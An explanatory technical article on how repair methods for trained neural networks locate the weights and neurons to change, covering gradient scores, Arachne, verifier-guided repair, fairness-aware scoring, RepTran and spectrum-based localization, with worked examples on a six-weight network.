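# Locating the neurons and weights to change before repairing a neural network

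## What is a fault in a trained network, and why locate it before repair?

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it meets a stated requirement while keeping its other behaviour. The requirement may be to correctly label a few photographs that the network gets wrong, to stop favouring men over women when predicting income, or, in a collision-avoidance system, never to turn an aircraft towards a nearby one. Most repair methods change only some of the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, which requires a rule for choosing them. Researchers call this step fault localization, a term from software debugging. The selected weights, neurons or layers are the repair site.

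The obvious alternative is to retrain the network with the failing examples added. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a case where this is unattractive. SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 parameters, had an accuracy of 93.6% on the standard ImageNet photographs but only 18% on a collection of natural images that such networks tend to misclassify. Retraining it took days or weeks on the hardware of the time. The original data may also be private or lost, and retraining can introduce new errors. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same situation, in which a deployed model has begun to fail and whoever deployed it can read and change its weights but may have no further training data.

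### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. An input's activation pattern is the set of neurons that are on for that input. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, within which the output is a linear function of the input.

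The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and six weights, few enough to work through by hand.

```
h1 = ReLU(1·x1 + 0·x2)
h2 = ReLU(1·x1 + 2·x2)
m  = 2·h1 − 1·h2
```

The number m is the margin. A positive m means class A and a negative m means class B. The input F = (1, 1) should be A, but h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so m = 2 − 3 = −1 and the network outputs B. F is therefore a failing input. The network correctly classifies P = (2, 0) as A, with m = 2, and Q = (0, 1) as B, with m = −2, so P and Q are passing inputs.

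Training uses a loss function to measure how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the output layer back to the input, and training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the margin m. At F, h2 equals 3, so each 0.1 taken off the output weight on h2 raises m by 0.3. To bring m above zero, that weight has to fall by more than 1/3.

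### What a repair has to achieve

Point-wise repair corrects a network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) defines it as finding a modified network f̂ such that f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every failing input x₁ to x_L, where yᵢ is the correct output for xᵢ. For a classifier, the correct class only needs to get the highest score.

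Region-wise repair covers infinitely many inputs at once, which no list of test cases can do. Ma and colleagues define a set of inputs φ_in and a set of permitted outputs φ_out, and require a network f̃ such that f̃(x) is in φ_out for every x in φ_in. Their input set is a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. If the two bounds are equal for every coordinate, the box is a single input. One of their examples comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network must output "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away and slow enough.

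The difference matters even in the small network. Lowering the output weight on h2 from 1 to 0.6 gives m = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at F, which repairs the point. But if class A is required over the whole square where x1 and x2 both run from 0.9 to 1.1, the region still contains failures, because the new margin at the corner (0.9, 1.1) is −0.06. Lowering the weight to 0.5 repairs the whole square. Both neurons are on throughout it, so the margin is linear there and its minimum, 0.25, is at a corner.

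Neither definition protects the rest of the network's behaviour, since a network that answers A to every input also counts as a repair of F. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) therefore look for the repaired network with the smallest semantic distance from the original, meaning the probability that the two give different predictions for the same input. In practice they used the difference in accuracy instead, which is a looser measure. A repair that corrects fifty inputs and spoils fifty others changes a hundred predictions but leaves accuracy unchanged.

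Two separate rates avoid this problem. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a repair method that searches for new values of a few weights, define

- repair rate = failing inputs corrected ÷ all failing inputs considered
- break rate = passing inputs made wrong ÷ all passing inputs considered

The repair and breakage rates have different denominators. In one experiment, on a small network that sorts pictures of clothing, Arachne corrected on average 8.7% of the 107 failing inputs selected for repair and broke 0.7% of the passing ones. But the 10,000 test pictures included more than eight passing inputs for every failing one, and the repaired network gave about 17 fewer correct answers than the original.

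Broken inputs are one kind of side effect, a term for any unwanted change in behaviour. Many papers report side effects as drawdown, the accuracy the network loses on its original task. Both measures depend on which inputs researchers test.

### A routine taken from debugging

In ordinary software, fault localization uses test results. As *FairFLRep* (2025) explains, a statement in a program looks suspicious if many failing tests execute it and few passing tests do. Automated repair tools such as GenProg then generate altered versions of the program and check each one against the tests.

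Sohn and colleagues applied both steps to networks. Their localization step looks for weights with a large effect on failing inputs and a small effect on passing ones. The repair step tries new values for those weights and scores each candidate by how many failing inputs it corrects and how many passing inputs stay correct. Later work follows the same outline. The method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) first checks whether the network violates the required property. If it does, the method finds suspicious layers, then suspicious neurons within them, and then repairs the network. According to Ma and colleagues, most methods without a mathematical guarantee begin with localization, while earlier methods for provable repair hold the activation pattern fixed and use a constraint solver.

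The analogy with software is imperfect. A software test runs some statements and skips others, but an input to a fully connected network passes through almost every weight, except where a neuron is off or an input is zero. Localization in a network therefore has to measure how much each neuron or weight influences the output, rather than only whether it was used.

Every weight takes part in a network's output, but locating the ones to change first makes the search for a repair smaller. Even simple networks have thousands of weights, and Sohn and colleagues judged that searching over all of them would take too much computation. Sun and colleagues concede that a wrong decision "could easily be the collective result of all neurons", but think that treating every neuron as responsible is unlikely to help. The other reason to locate first is the hope that a small edit will do less damage, which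 has to be tested by experiment.

Choosing which parameters to change is itself a hard problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines region-wise repair with a budget as the problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make the network give permitted outputs on every input in the region. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in all cases?" If the new values can be any real numbers that satisfy linear constraints, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, a class where the choice ranges over real numbers. These are upper bounds, and Wurm conjectures that they are exact.

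SqueezeNet has about 265 billion pairs of weights. Localization methods avoid checking every pair by scoring each weight or neuron separately and selecting those with the highest scores. This can miss weights that are useful only in combination.

### Does a trained network contain faults?

The IEEE glossary, which *Mutation Testing framework for Machine Learning* (2021) cites, defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program, and a failure as the inability to perform a required function. A misclassified photograph is plainly a failure, but it is much less clear what the incorrect step would be, since nobody wrote the weights. It is therefore also unclear whether the network contains a wrong weight to find, as the vocabulary of debugging suggests.

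Sohn and colleagues raise this doubt about their own method. They accept that developers commit some faults in networks, such as choosing the wrong kind of layer, but they consider the misclassifications that Arachne targets different, because anyone who trains a network expects some of them. The first version of *Arachne* (2019) says more bluntly that programmers commit faults in code, whereas the misbehaviour of networks simply emerges. Both versions use the word "fault" for convenience, without settling the philosophical question of whether such misbehaviour is a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly argues that a wrong answer does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee full accuracy.

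Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, trace the difficulty to how networks are made. Mutation testing plants small errors in a program to see whether its tests catch them, and it assumes that programmers write code close to the correct version. For a network, the training algorithm largely takes the programmer's place, and Panichella and Liem argue that "close to the correct version" then has no clear meaning. A perfect fit to the training data would be a defect, since it implies overfitting. Training twice on the same data can also produce different weights, so there is no single reference version to compare against. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that the assumptions of classical mutation testing do not carry over directly.

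Other researchers keep the word "fault" but define it differently. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a definition by Humbatova and colleagues, in which a fault is an inadequacy caused by a human mistake during development or training. This definition fits a wrong learning rate well but leaves out most of what weight repair tries to fix. *CAFD* (2026) treats faults as distinct root causes of failures and estimates their number by clustering failing inputs that a separate image network represents as similar. Such clusters may be a good way to count kinds of error, but they do not identify any weights to change.

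For repair, the most workable interpretation is that the located weights are one place, possibly among many, where a change can meet the requirement without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Six repairs for one failure

In the small network, every one of the six weights can repair F by itself and keep P and Q correct.

| Weight changed | Original value | Values that work | Example | m at F | m at P | m at Q |
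|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | above 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | −2 |
| x2 to h1 | 0 | between 0.5 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | below 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | −2 |
| x2 to h2 | 2 | between 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.9 |
| h1 to output | 2 | above 3 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | −2 |
| h2 to output (subtracted) | 1 | between 0 and 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −1.2 |

The three inputs are not enough to identify the faulty weight. If someone had made this network by changing one weight in a correct one, that weight could have been any of the six. Changing a weight can also correct a failure that the weight did not help produce. The weight from x2 to h1 is zero, so it contributes nothing to the wrong answer at F, but raising it to 0.6 corrects that answer.

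A repair can succeed without undoing the fault, even when the fault is known. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, altered one output of small 1,218-weight networks that play repeated games and asked a language model to repair them. Undoing the planted change required editing two weights. The model succeeded in 4 of 18 attempts, each time by changing a single weight, which produced a different but equally optimal policy. A test that compared each patch with the planted fault would have rejected all four.

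Even a human mistake can have more than one fix. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, studied errors in the setup of training, such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. They first compared each tool's output with the one recorded fix for each error. The best existing localization tool had an average recall (the share of listed faults that a tool finds) of 0.31. The best recall rose to 0.61 when they also accepted alternative fixes that worked as well or better, so much of the apparent failure to locate faults came from counting only one fix as correct.

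### Few weights changed, or few inputs affected

All six repairs are local in the sense that each changes one weight, but none is local in the sense of changing the network's behaviour on few inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1. The original network assigns A to a quarter of them. Setting the output weight on h2 to 0.6 raises this share to about 57%, reversing the answer on nearly a third of the square. The other five repairs reverse it on between 27% and 35%.

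Even more carefully chosen values would change the class of other points along with F. The network adds no constants inside its neurons, so doubling both inputs doubles the margin. Any new set of weights that puts F in class A therefore also puts (2, 2), (50, 50) and every other point on that line in class A. If B was the right answer at some of those points, the repair has broken them, but the break rate measured on P and Q alone would be zero.

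Fu and Li object to weight repair in general because restricting an edit to a few weights or one layer constrains the edit's structure but doesn't limit how the outputs change. Sotoudeh and Thakur show part of the mechanism in a ReLU network with a single input. Raising one weight from 1 to 2 changed the slope of the output in one linear region and moved the region's edge from 1 to 0.5, so inputs that had belonged to the neighbouring region now followed a different formula.

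In a large model, a very small edit can do severe damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck them. In a model with 72 billion parameters and more than 1.1 billion neurons, setting the outputs of three neurons to zero was enough. The damage was abrupt. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, "Paris" remained its top answer after they removed one or two critical neurons, but fell to rank 30,698 after they removed a third. Qin and colleagues picked these neurons for the harm their removal could do, so the result does not describe a typical repair, but it does show that the number of edited units is not a measure of safety.

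Conversely, an edit can add many weights and affect few inputs. Fu and Li attach a small patch network to the unchanged original network. The patch corrects the output inside the linear region that holds the failing input and fades to zero just outside it. Regions that do not border the repaired one keep their old outputs exactly. However, the network becomes larger, and the correction reaches few other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur considered a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 96.5% to 20% in fog, and wanted a repair that would also work on foggy images nobody had collected yet. They ask for correct behaviour on inputs similar to the failing ones and unchanged behaviour on dissimilar ones. This requirement does not specify how similar an input must be before the repair should affect it.

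## How do gradients and forward influence rank individual weights?

The size of a weight's gradient on a failing input takes the least compute of any localization score, since one backpropagation pass gives it for every weight. In the small network from the previous section, h1 = ReLU(1·x1 + 0·x2), h2 = ReLU(1·x1 + 2·x2) and m = 2·h1 − 1·h2. At the failing input F = (1, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 3 and m is −1.

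The gradient of m with respect to an output weight is the value of the hidden neuron that feeds it, negated for h2 because the network subtracts h2. The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight is its input multiplied by the output weight of the hidden neuron it feeds, again negated for h2, provided that neuron is on.

| Weight | Gradient of m at F | Change that brings m to zero |
|---|---|---|
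| h2 to output (subtracted) | −3 | 1/3 |
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x2 to h1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | −1 | 1 |

The last column follows from the gradient. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, m is a linear function of any single weight, so changing a weight with gradient g by Δ changes the margin to m + gΔ. The margin reaches zero when |Δ| = |m| / |g|, and a slightly larger change in the same direction repairs F. The weight with the largest |g|, here the output weight on h2, therefore needs the smallest change.

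### Where a plain gradient misleads

The formula fails when a neuron has to switch on or off. Suppose the input (−1, 1) also belongs in class A. For this input, h1 is off, h2 is 1 and m is −1. All three weights connected to h1 have a gradient of zero because a small change to any of them doesn't affect the output, so a gradient ranking puts them last. But raising the weight from x2 to h1 from 0 to 1.6 switches h1 on and gives m = 0.2, which corrects the classification.

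Saturated neurons cause a milder version of the same problem. The output of the activation function tanh levels off near −1 and 1. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about a hundredth of its slope at 0. A weight that feeds such a neuron gets a very low score, even if a large change to that weight would reverse the neuron's output.

Gradients from several failing inputs can also cancel. Suppose the network wrongly puts (1, 0.25) in class A, with m = 0.5, when it belongs in B. m must rise to correct F but fall to correct this input. Raising the weight from x1 to h1 raises m at the same rate for both, so the two gradients of the loss add up to zero and the weight looks irrelevant, although it strongly affects both answers. Arachne, the search-based repair method from the previous section, makes such conflicts less likely by targeting one kind of error at a time, such as one class mistaken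 for another.

A gradient on failing inputs also does not show how changing a weight affects other inputs. The output weight on h2 needs the smallest change at F, but changing it moves the margin for every input at which h2 is on, including the passing inputs P = (2, 0) and Q = (0, 1). The weight from x2 to h1 needs a larger change, but changing it has no effect on P, where x2 is zero.

### Arachne's bidirectional localization

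The journal version of *Arachne* adds a second score, forward impact, and computes both scores on passing as well as failing inputs. Its localization step has five parts.

1. Draw a random sample of passing inputs, as many as there are failing inputs. A trained network usually has far more passing inputs, and this keeps the two sets equal.
2. For every weight, compute the gradient loss, meaning the absolute value of the gradient of the loss, once on the failing inputs and once on the passing ones.
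3. Compute the forward impact of every weight on the same two sets.
4. For each score, divide the value on failing inputs by 1 plus the value on passing inputs. The 1 prevents division by zero.
5. Select the weights on the Pareto front of the two ratios, those that no other weight matches on both and beats on at least one.

For a weight w_ij that connects neuron i to neuron j, the forward impact is

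```
forward impact = (o_i · w_ij) / (Σ_l o_l · w_lj)  ×  ∂O/∂o_j
```

Here o_i is the average output of neuron i, the sum runs over all neurons l that feed neuron j, and O is the network's final output. The first factor is the weight's share of neuron j's total input. The second is the rate at which O changes with neuron j's output.

Gradient loss measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed, whereas forward impact measures how much the weight contributes at its current value. A weight can contribute a lot without being responsible for the error, so Arachne treats the two scores as competing objectives instead of adding them.

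The four first-layer weights of the small network are enough to show the calculation. The table uses m in place of both the loss and the final output, and ignores signs. At F, for example, x1 contributes 1 to h2 and x2 contributes 2, so their shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The output weight on h2 is 1, so these shares are also the forward impacts.

| Weight | Gradient at F | Impact at F | Gradient at P | Impact at P | Gradient ratio | Impact ratio |
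|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| x2 to h1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

With F alone, the front consists of the weight from x1 to h1, which no other weight exceeds on either score. Adding P moves the front to the two weights from x2. The weight from x2 to h1 has the highest gradient ratio, and the weight from x2 to h2 matches the weight from x1 to h1 on impact and exceeds it on gradient. The change makes sense because x2 is zero at P, so neither weight can affect P's margin.

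Whether tied weights belong on the front depends on how it is defined. *Arachne* describes the front as the weights that no other weight exceeds on both scores. Under that wording, the weight from x1 to h1 would stay on the front after P is added.

The result also depends on which passing inputs are in the sample. With one failing input, Arachne draws one passing input, which could as easily be Q as P. At Q, x1 is zero, so the weight from x1 to h1 has no effect and keeps both its scores of 2. The front then contains only that weight and has no weight in common with the front from P. A larger sample would presumably give more stable results, but Arachne draws only as many passing inputs as there are failing ones, and there are often few of those.

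The added 1 makes the ranking depend on the scale of the margin. Dividing the margin by 100 changes no classification, but it changes the front to the two weights that enter h1. All the scores on P are then tiny compared with 1, so every denominator is close to 1 and the passing input barely affects the ranking. This can also happen in practice with cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, because inputs that the network classifies correctly and confidently have gradients close to zero. Gradients also depend on how the weights are scaled.

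Forward impact also has two weaknesses. A weight of zero always has a forward impact of zero, so a connection that ought to exist can reach the front only through its gradient. The normalization can inflate scores when contributions cancel. At the input (−1.9, 1), h2 receives −1.9 from x1 and 2 from x2, which sum to 0.1. As written, the formula gives shares of −19 and 20, so both weights look extremely influential although h2 is barely active.

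*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced a simpler first version of the method, which considered only the weights entering the output layer to keep the search small. It sorted these weights by their gradient loss on the failing inputs, kept a fixed number from the top and computed forward impact only for those. Forward impact was the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron feeding it, without normalization. Localization did not use passing inputs, but the particle swarm that then searched for new weights (differential evolution in the journal version) used them to judge each candidate.

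On the small network at F, the 2019 procedure picks the output weight on h2, which has a gradient of 3 and an impact of 3. The output weight on h1 has a gradient of 1 and an impact of 2. In the output layer, the two scores are not fully independent because both are multiples of the output of the neuron feeding the weight, so both are zero when that neuron is off. The journal version's formula can be used in any layer because its second factor measures the effect of neuron j through the rest of the network.

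### Ranking neurons again after every change

A ranking becomes out of date as soon as the repair changes the network. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, therefore ranked neurons by gradient, made one small change and ranked them again. They wanted region-wise repair with a guarantee, so the process begins and ends with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network meets the requirement everywhere in a region.

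If the proof fails, the method splits the region in two and handles each half separately, for as long as the verifier allows further splitting. In each region that still fails, it finds a failing input, called a counterexample. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the counterexample with respect to the output of each neuron.
2. Choose the neuron with the largest gradient.
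3. Replace its output with a constant, equal to the old output minus the gradient times a step size.
4. Check the counterexample and, if the network now handles it correctly, run the verifier on the whole region.

The loop stops when the proof succeeds. It stops without a proof after an hour or once it has changed 5% of the neurons. Dong and colleagues also allowed at most 50 changes to any one neuron, so that the search would not get stuck on a neuron with too little influence to complete the repair.

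At F, the gradient of m is 2 for the output of h1 and −1 for the output of h2, so this method picks h1. The ranking of weights instead put the output weight on h2 first, because the gradient of an output weight depends on the size of the signal passing through it, and h2 is three times as large as h1. With −m as the loss and a step size of 0.1, three steps raise h1 from 1 to 1.6 and m from −1 to 0.2.

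However, h1 is now 1.6 for every input. At Q the margin becomes 1.2, so the output changes from B, which is correct, to A. Dong and colleagues handle this with a gate that sends inputs in a repaired region to the network repaired for that region and all others to the original network.

On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the method repaired 98.46% of the failing regions and changed an average of about 3 of the 300 neurons in each network. It also repaired most of the image classifiers around the chosen pictures. But the gate was necessary to preserve accuracy on other inputs. When Dong and colleagues ran the repaired classifiers on the whole test set without it, the largest handwritten-digit network, whose repairs had changed about 14 neurons on average, kept only about 66% of its original accuracy. A high gradient at one counterexample was good evidence about nearby inputs but poor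 evidence about distant ones. Dong and colleagues also relied on inputs being close together when they used one counterexample to represent a small region, and repairing one counterexample in such a region often repaired the others.

Taking the gradient with respect to a neuron's output also avoids the problem with off neurons. At the input (−1, 1), where every weight connected to h1 had a gradient of zero, the output of h1 has a gradient of 2. The method can therefore change that output from 0 to 0.6 and repair the network on this input.

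Saturation in the loss can still slow the method down. When the requirement is that a certain class must not win, the loss is the probability p that the network gives to that class. Its slope with respect to the class's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The steps are therefore about 25 times smaller when the network is nearly certain of the forbidden class than when p is 0.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Always taking the largest gradient does not guarantee the fewest changed neurons, and the search can end in a local optimum.

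*Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) returned to point-wise repair and to weights. Its tool, I-REPAIR, uses gradients to make localized changes for a finite set of misclassified inputs, without access to the training set. Kim and colleagues describe its aim as changing the predictions for those inputs with as little effect as possible on data already classified correctly, the same balance that Arachne seeks with its ratios. Henriksen and colleagues reported that, in the most favourable comparison, I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by 90% relative to other leading repair methods of the time.

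### Scoring weights for unfairness

A network can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes on one group. *FairFLRep* adapts Arachne's scores to this case by computing gradient loss and forward impact separately for two groups, for example women and men. It considers only the weights that enter the last layer. If the network predicts the sensitive attribute itself, such as gender, the score of a weight is

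```
score = W_neg · a / (1 + b)  −  W_pos · c / (1 + d)
```

where a and b are the weight's gradient loss on misclassified inputs from the disadvantaged and the favoured group, and c and d are the same quantities on correctly classified inputs. A second score uses forward impact in place of gradient loss, and the repair site is the Pareto front of the two.

The factors W_neg and W_pos measure how unequal the groups are. *FairFLRep* defines them by comparing the observed share of each group among the errors and the correct answers with the share expected from an unbiased network. After cancellation the definitions become quite simple:

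- W_neg = error rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ error rate of the favoured group
- W_pos = accuracy of the favoured group ÷ accuracy of the disadvantaged group

*FairFLRep* gives an example with five women and five men in which the network misclassifies three of the women and one of the men. The error rates are 60% for women and 20% for men, so W_neg is 3. The accuracies are 40% and 80%, so W_pos is 2. Links to errors on women therefore raise a weight's score heavily, and the score drops if correct answers for women also depend on that weight.

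The formula does not protect the favoured group in the same way. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.2 and c is 0.5. If correct answers for men do not depend on the weight, d is 0 and the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If they depend on it strongly and d is 1, the score rises to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If two weights are otherwise alike, the method ranks the one whose change is more likely to disturb correct answers for men higher. Changing that weight might reduce the measured gap by making men worse off. The search for new weights does not prevent this, since it optimizes a fairness measure without explicitly accounting for overall accuracy.

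When the network predicts one attribute but must be fair across another, such as predicting gender fairly across races, *FairFLRep* divides the answers by class instead of by correctness. The rest of the procedure is similar. In both cases, a high score means that a weight is more closely connected with predictions for one group than for the other. It does not show that the weight carries information about gender or race.

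The method also changes the forward impact formula by adding the receiving neuron's bias (a constant the neuron adds to its input) to each weight's contribution. A weight can then appear influential even when it receives nothing because the neuron before it is off.

### A neuron score for Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, contain feed-forward blocks. Each block expands its input into a wider layer of intermediate neurons, then reduces it to its original width. Earlier research suggests that these intermediate neurons store learned associations. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs an image classifier in which each block has 768 inputs, 3,072 intermediate neurons and 768 outputs, or about 4.7 million weights.

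Arachne's Pareto front contained only 11 of these weights on average, and its size is not adjustable. Ishimoto and colleagues also thought that Arachne's scores reflect too little of the intermediate neurons' importance. Their method, RepTran, scores those neurons first, using two quantities that need only one forward pass per input.

The first quantity, VDiff, measures how differently a neuron's activity varies on correct and misclassified inputs. For each set of inputs, RepTran adds the neuron's variance to the absolute values of its covariances with all the other intermediate neurons. VDiff is the absolute difference between the two totals. If a neuron's total is 5 on correct inputs and 1.5 on misclassified ones, its VDiff is 3.5, and swapping the totals would give the same value. The second quantity, MisAct, is the neuron's average activation on the misclassified inputs.

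RepTran rescales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them to get the neuron score. Every weight in the block connects to exactly one intermediate neuron, so RepTran multiplies both the weight's gradient loss and its forward impact by that neuron's score. It then rescales the two results, takes their weighted average (equally weighted by default), and selects as many of the top-ranked weights as the user wants. This loses the main feature of the Pareto front, which is not having to decide how much each score should count.

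Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran on 18 groups of similar errors. By changing 472 weights, it corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors in images not used for the repair, and it broke 1.5% of the correct answers. Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. RepTran changed about forty times as many weights as Arachne, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its score. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore built a variant of Arachne that selects any chosen number of weights by the average of its two scores. RepTran still tended to repair more at every number they tried, so the neuron score seems to add useful information.

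Changing the weights that RepTran selects can also break correct predictions. In the case with the highest repair rate, 95.2%, RepTran corrected about 20 of 21 targeted test images. It also caused the network to misclassify roughly 80 of the 9,118 test images it had originally classified correctly, a break rate of 0.9%. Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that the method tends to choose weights with a strong influence on the output, which helps it correct errors but also makes it break more correct predictions.

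Because of this multiplication, a neuron score close to zero puts all 1,536 weights connected to that neuron at the bottom of the ranking, whatever their gradients. MisAct is higher for neurons that are active on failing inputs, so RepTran is likely to miss a neuron that contributed to the error by staying inactive. The estimate of VDiff may also be noisy, because each group had between 14 and 56 misclassified images for the repair, very few for estimating covariances among 3,072 neurons. Random errors in those covariances do not average out in a sum of absolute values, so a neuron can get a high VDiff just because its activity varies a lot.

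## What does comparing failing with passing inputs reveal about neurons?

Gradient methods need the network's derivatives, but a simpler approach only records which neurons are active when the network fails and which are active when it succeeds. It adapts spectrum-based fault localization, the software debugging rule from the first section that flags code run by many failing tests and few passing tests.

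### Counting when a neuron is active

In a network, neurons take the place of blocks of code, and a neuron counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold. The scores use four counts for each neuron:

- a_f and n_f, the numbers of failing inputs on which the neuron is active and not active
- a_p and n_p, the same numbers for passing inputs

Two common formulas, Tarantula and Ochiai, turn these counts into a score.

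```
Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_p / (a_p + n_p)]
Ochiai    = a_f / √((a_f + n_f) · (a_f + a_p))
```

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active on failing inputs and on passing inputs. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing inputs that activate the neuron and the share of the neuron's activations that come from failing inputs. The table shows three neurons in a test with 10 failing and 90 passing inputs.

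| Neuron | Active on failing inputs | Active on passing inputs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| c | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Tarantula ranks b first because no passing input activates it, even though b is inactive on eight of the ten failures. Ochiai ranks a higher than b, and a is active on most of the failures. Neuron c is always active, so its activity doesn't help distinguish failing inputs from passing ones.

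The small network from the previous sections shows how such a ranking can go wrong. Neuron h1 is active on the failing input F and the passing input P but not on the passing input Q, while h2 is active on all three. Tarantula scores h1 at 0.67 and h2 at 0.5, and Ochiai ranks them in the same order. But F belongs in class A, which needs a positive margin, and the margin is m = 2·h1 − h2. The top-ranked neuron, h1, therefore pushes F towards the correct answer, while h2 pushes it towards the wrong one. Counting activations also loses useful information, since h2 outputs 3 at F but only 2 at P and Q.

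*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first paper to score neurons this way. It scored only hidden neurons, and did so separately for each class because inputs from one class tend to activate similar neurons. Besides Tarantula and Ochiai, it tested a formula called D*, which divides the cube of a_f by a_p + n_f. For the three neurons in the table, D* gives 46.5, 1 and 11.1, so it ranks the always-active neuron c above b.

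Eniser and colleagues slightly altered images that a network had classified correctly, to raise the outputs of the most suspicious neurons, and measured the network's accuracy on the altered images. They did not repair the networks. In one classifier of handwritten digits, targeting ten suspicious neurons reduced accuracy to between 20% and 23%, depending on the formula, while targeting ten random neurons, spread similarly over the layers, left it at 75%. The results were weaker on the largest network for small colour photographs. Tarantula reduced accuracy to 62%, but Ochiai (88%) and D* (92%) did about as well as random choice (91%).

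Eniser and colleagues concluded that training had not set the weights of the suspicious neurons properly. Their experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that raising these neurons' outputs can cause new errors. It does not show that the neurons caused the network's existing errors. In the small network, raising the output of h1 from 0 to 1.1 at Q changes the answer from B, which is correct, to A, even though h1 supports the correct answer at F.

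Spectrum scores are still in use, though not always for neurons. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies them to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It scores voxels, which are small cubes of space, to predict failures.

### Neurons that depart from a learned pattern

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) tries to work out when a neuron should be active, which counting activations does not require. It records the activation pattern of one layer on many inputs and trains a decision tree to find rules, such as "if this neuron is off and that one is on, the network answers class 0". For each class, it keeps the rule that covers the most correctly classified inputs. This rule serves as the expected behaviour of an inner layer, for which the training data contain no right answers. On a failing input, any neuron whose state differs from the rule for the correct class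 becomes a suspect.

NNrepair then scores each weight that enters a suspect neuron. It averages the size of the signal the weight carries (the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron before it) over the failing inputs and subtracts the same average over the passing inputs. The weights with the highest scores become the variables of a constraint problem.

Usman and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The input (1.5, 2) belongs in class 0, but the network assigns it to class 1. Neuron N2 in the second hidden layer is off for correctly classified inputs of class 0 but on for the failing input, so it is a suspect. Its output is ReLU(2·N0 − 1.5·N1), where N0 is 2.5 and N1 is 2.75.

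The weight from N0 carries a signal of 5 on the failing input and 3 on average on the passing ones, a score of 2. The weight from N1 carries about 4.1 and 1.3, a score of 2.8, so NNrepair selects it. To switch N2 off, the change δ to this weight must satisfy

```
2 · 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) · 2.75 ≤ 0
```

which means that δ has to be about −0.32 or lower. Passing inputs of class 0 add similar constraints, so that N2 stays off for them. The solver returned δ = −0.4, and with the new weight of −1.9 the network answers class 0.

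In a second example, the method finds no neurons to select. The input (0.6, 1) belongs in class 1, but the repaired network puts it in class 0. Its activation pattern matches that of a correctly classified input of class 1, so no neuron differs from the expected behaviour. Usman and colleagues repair the last layer in such cases.

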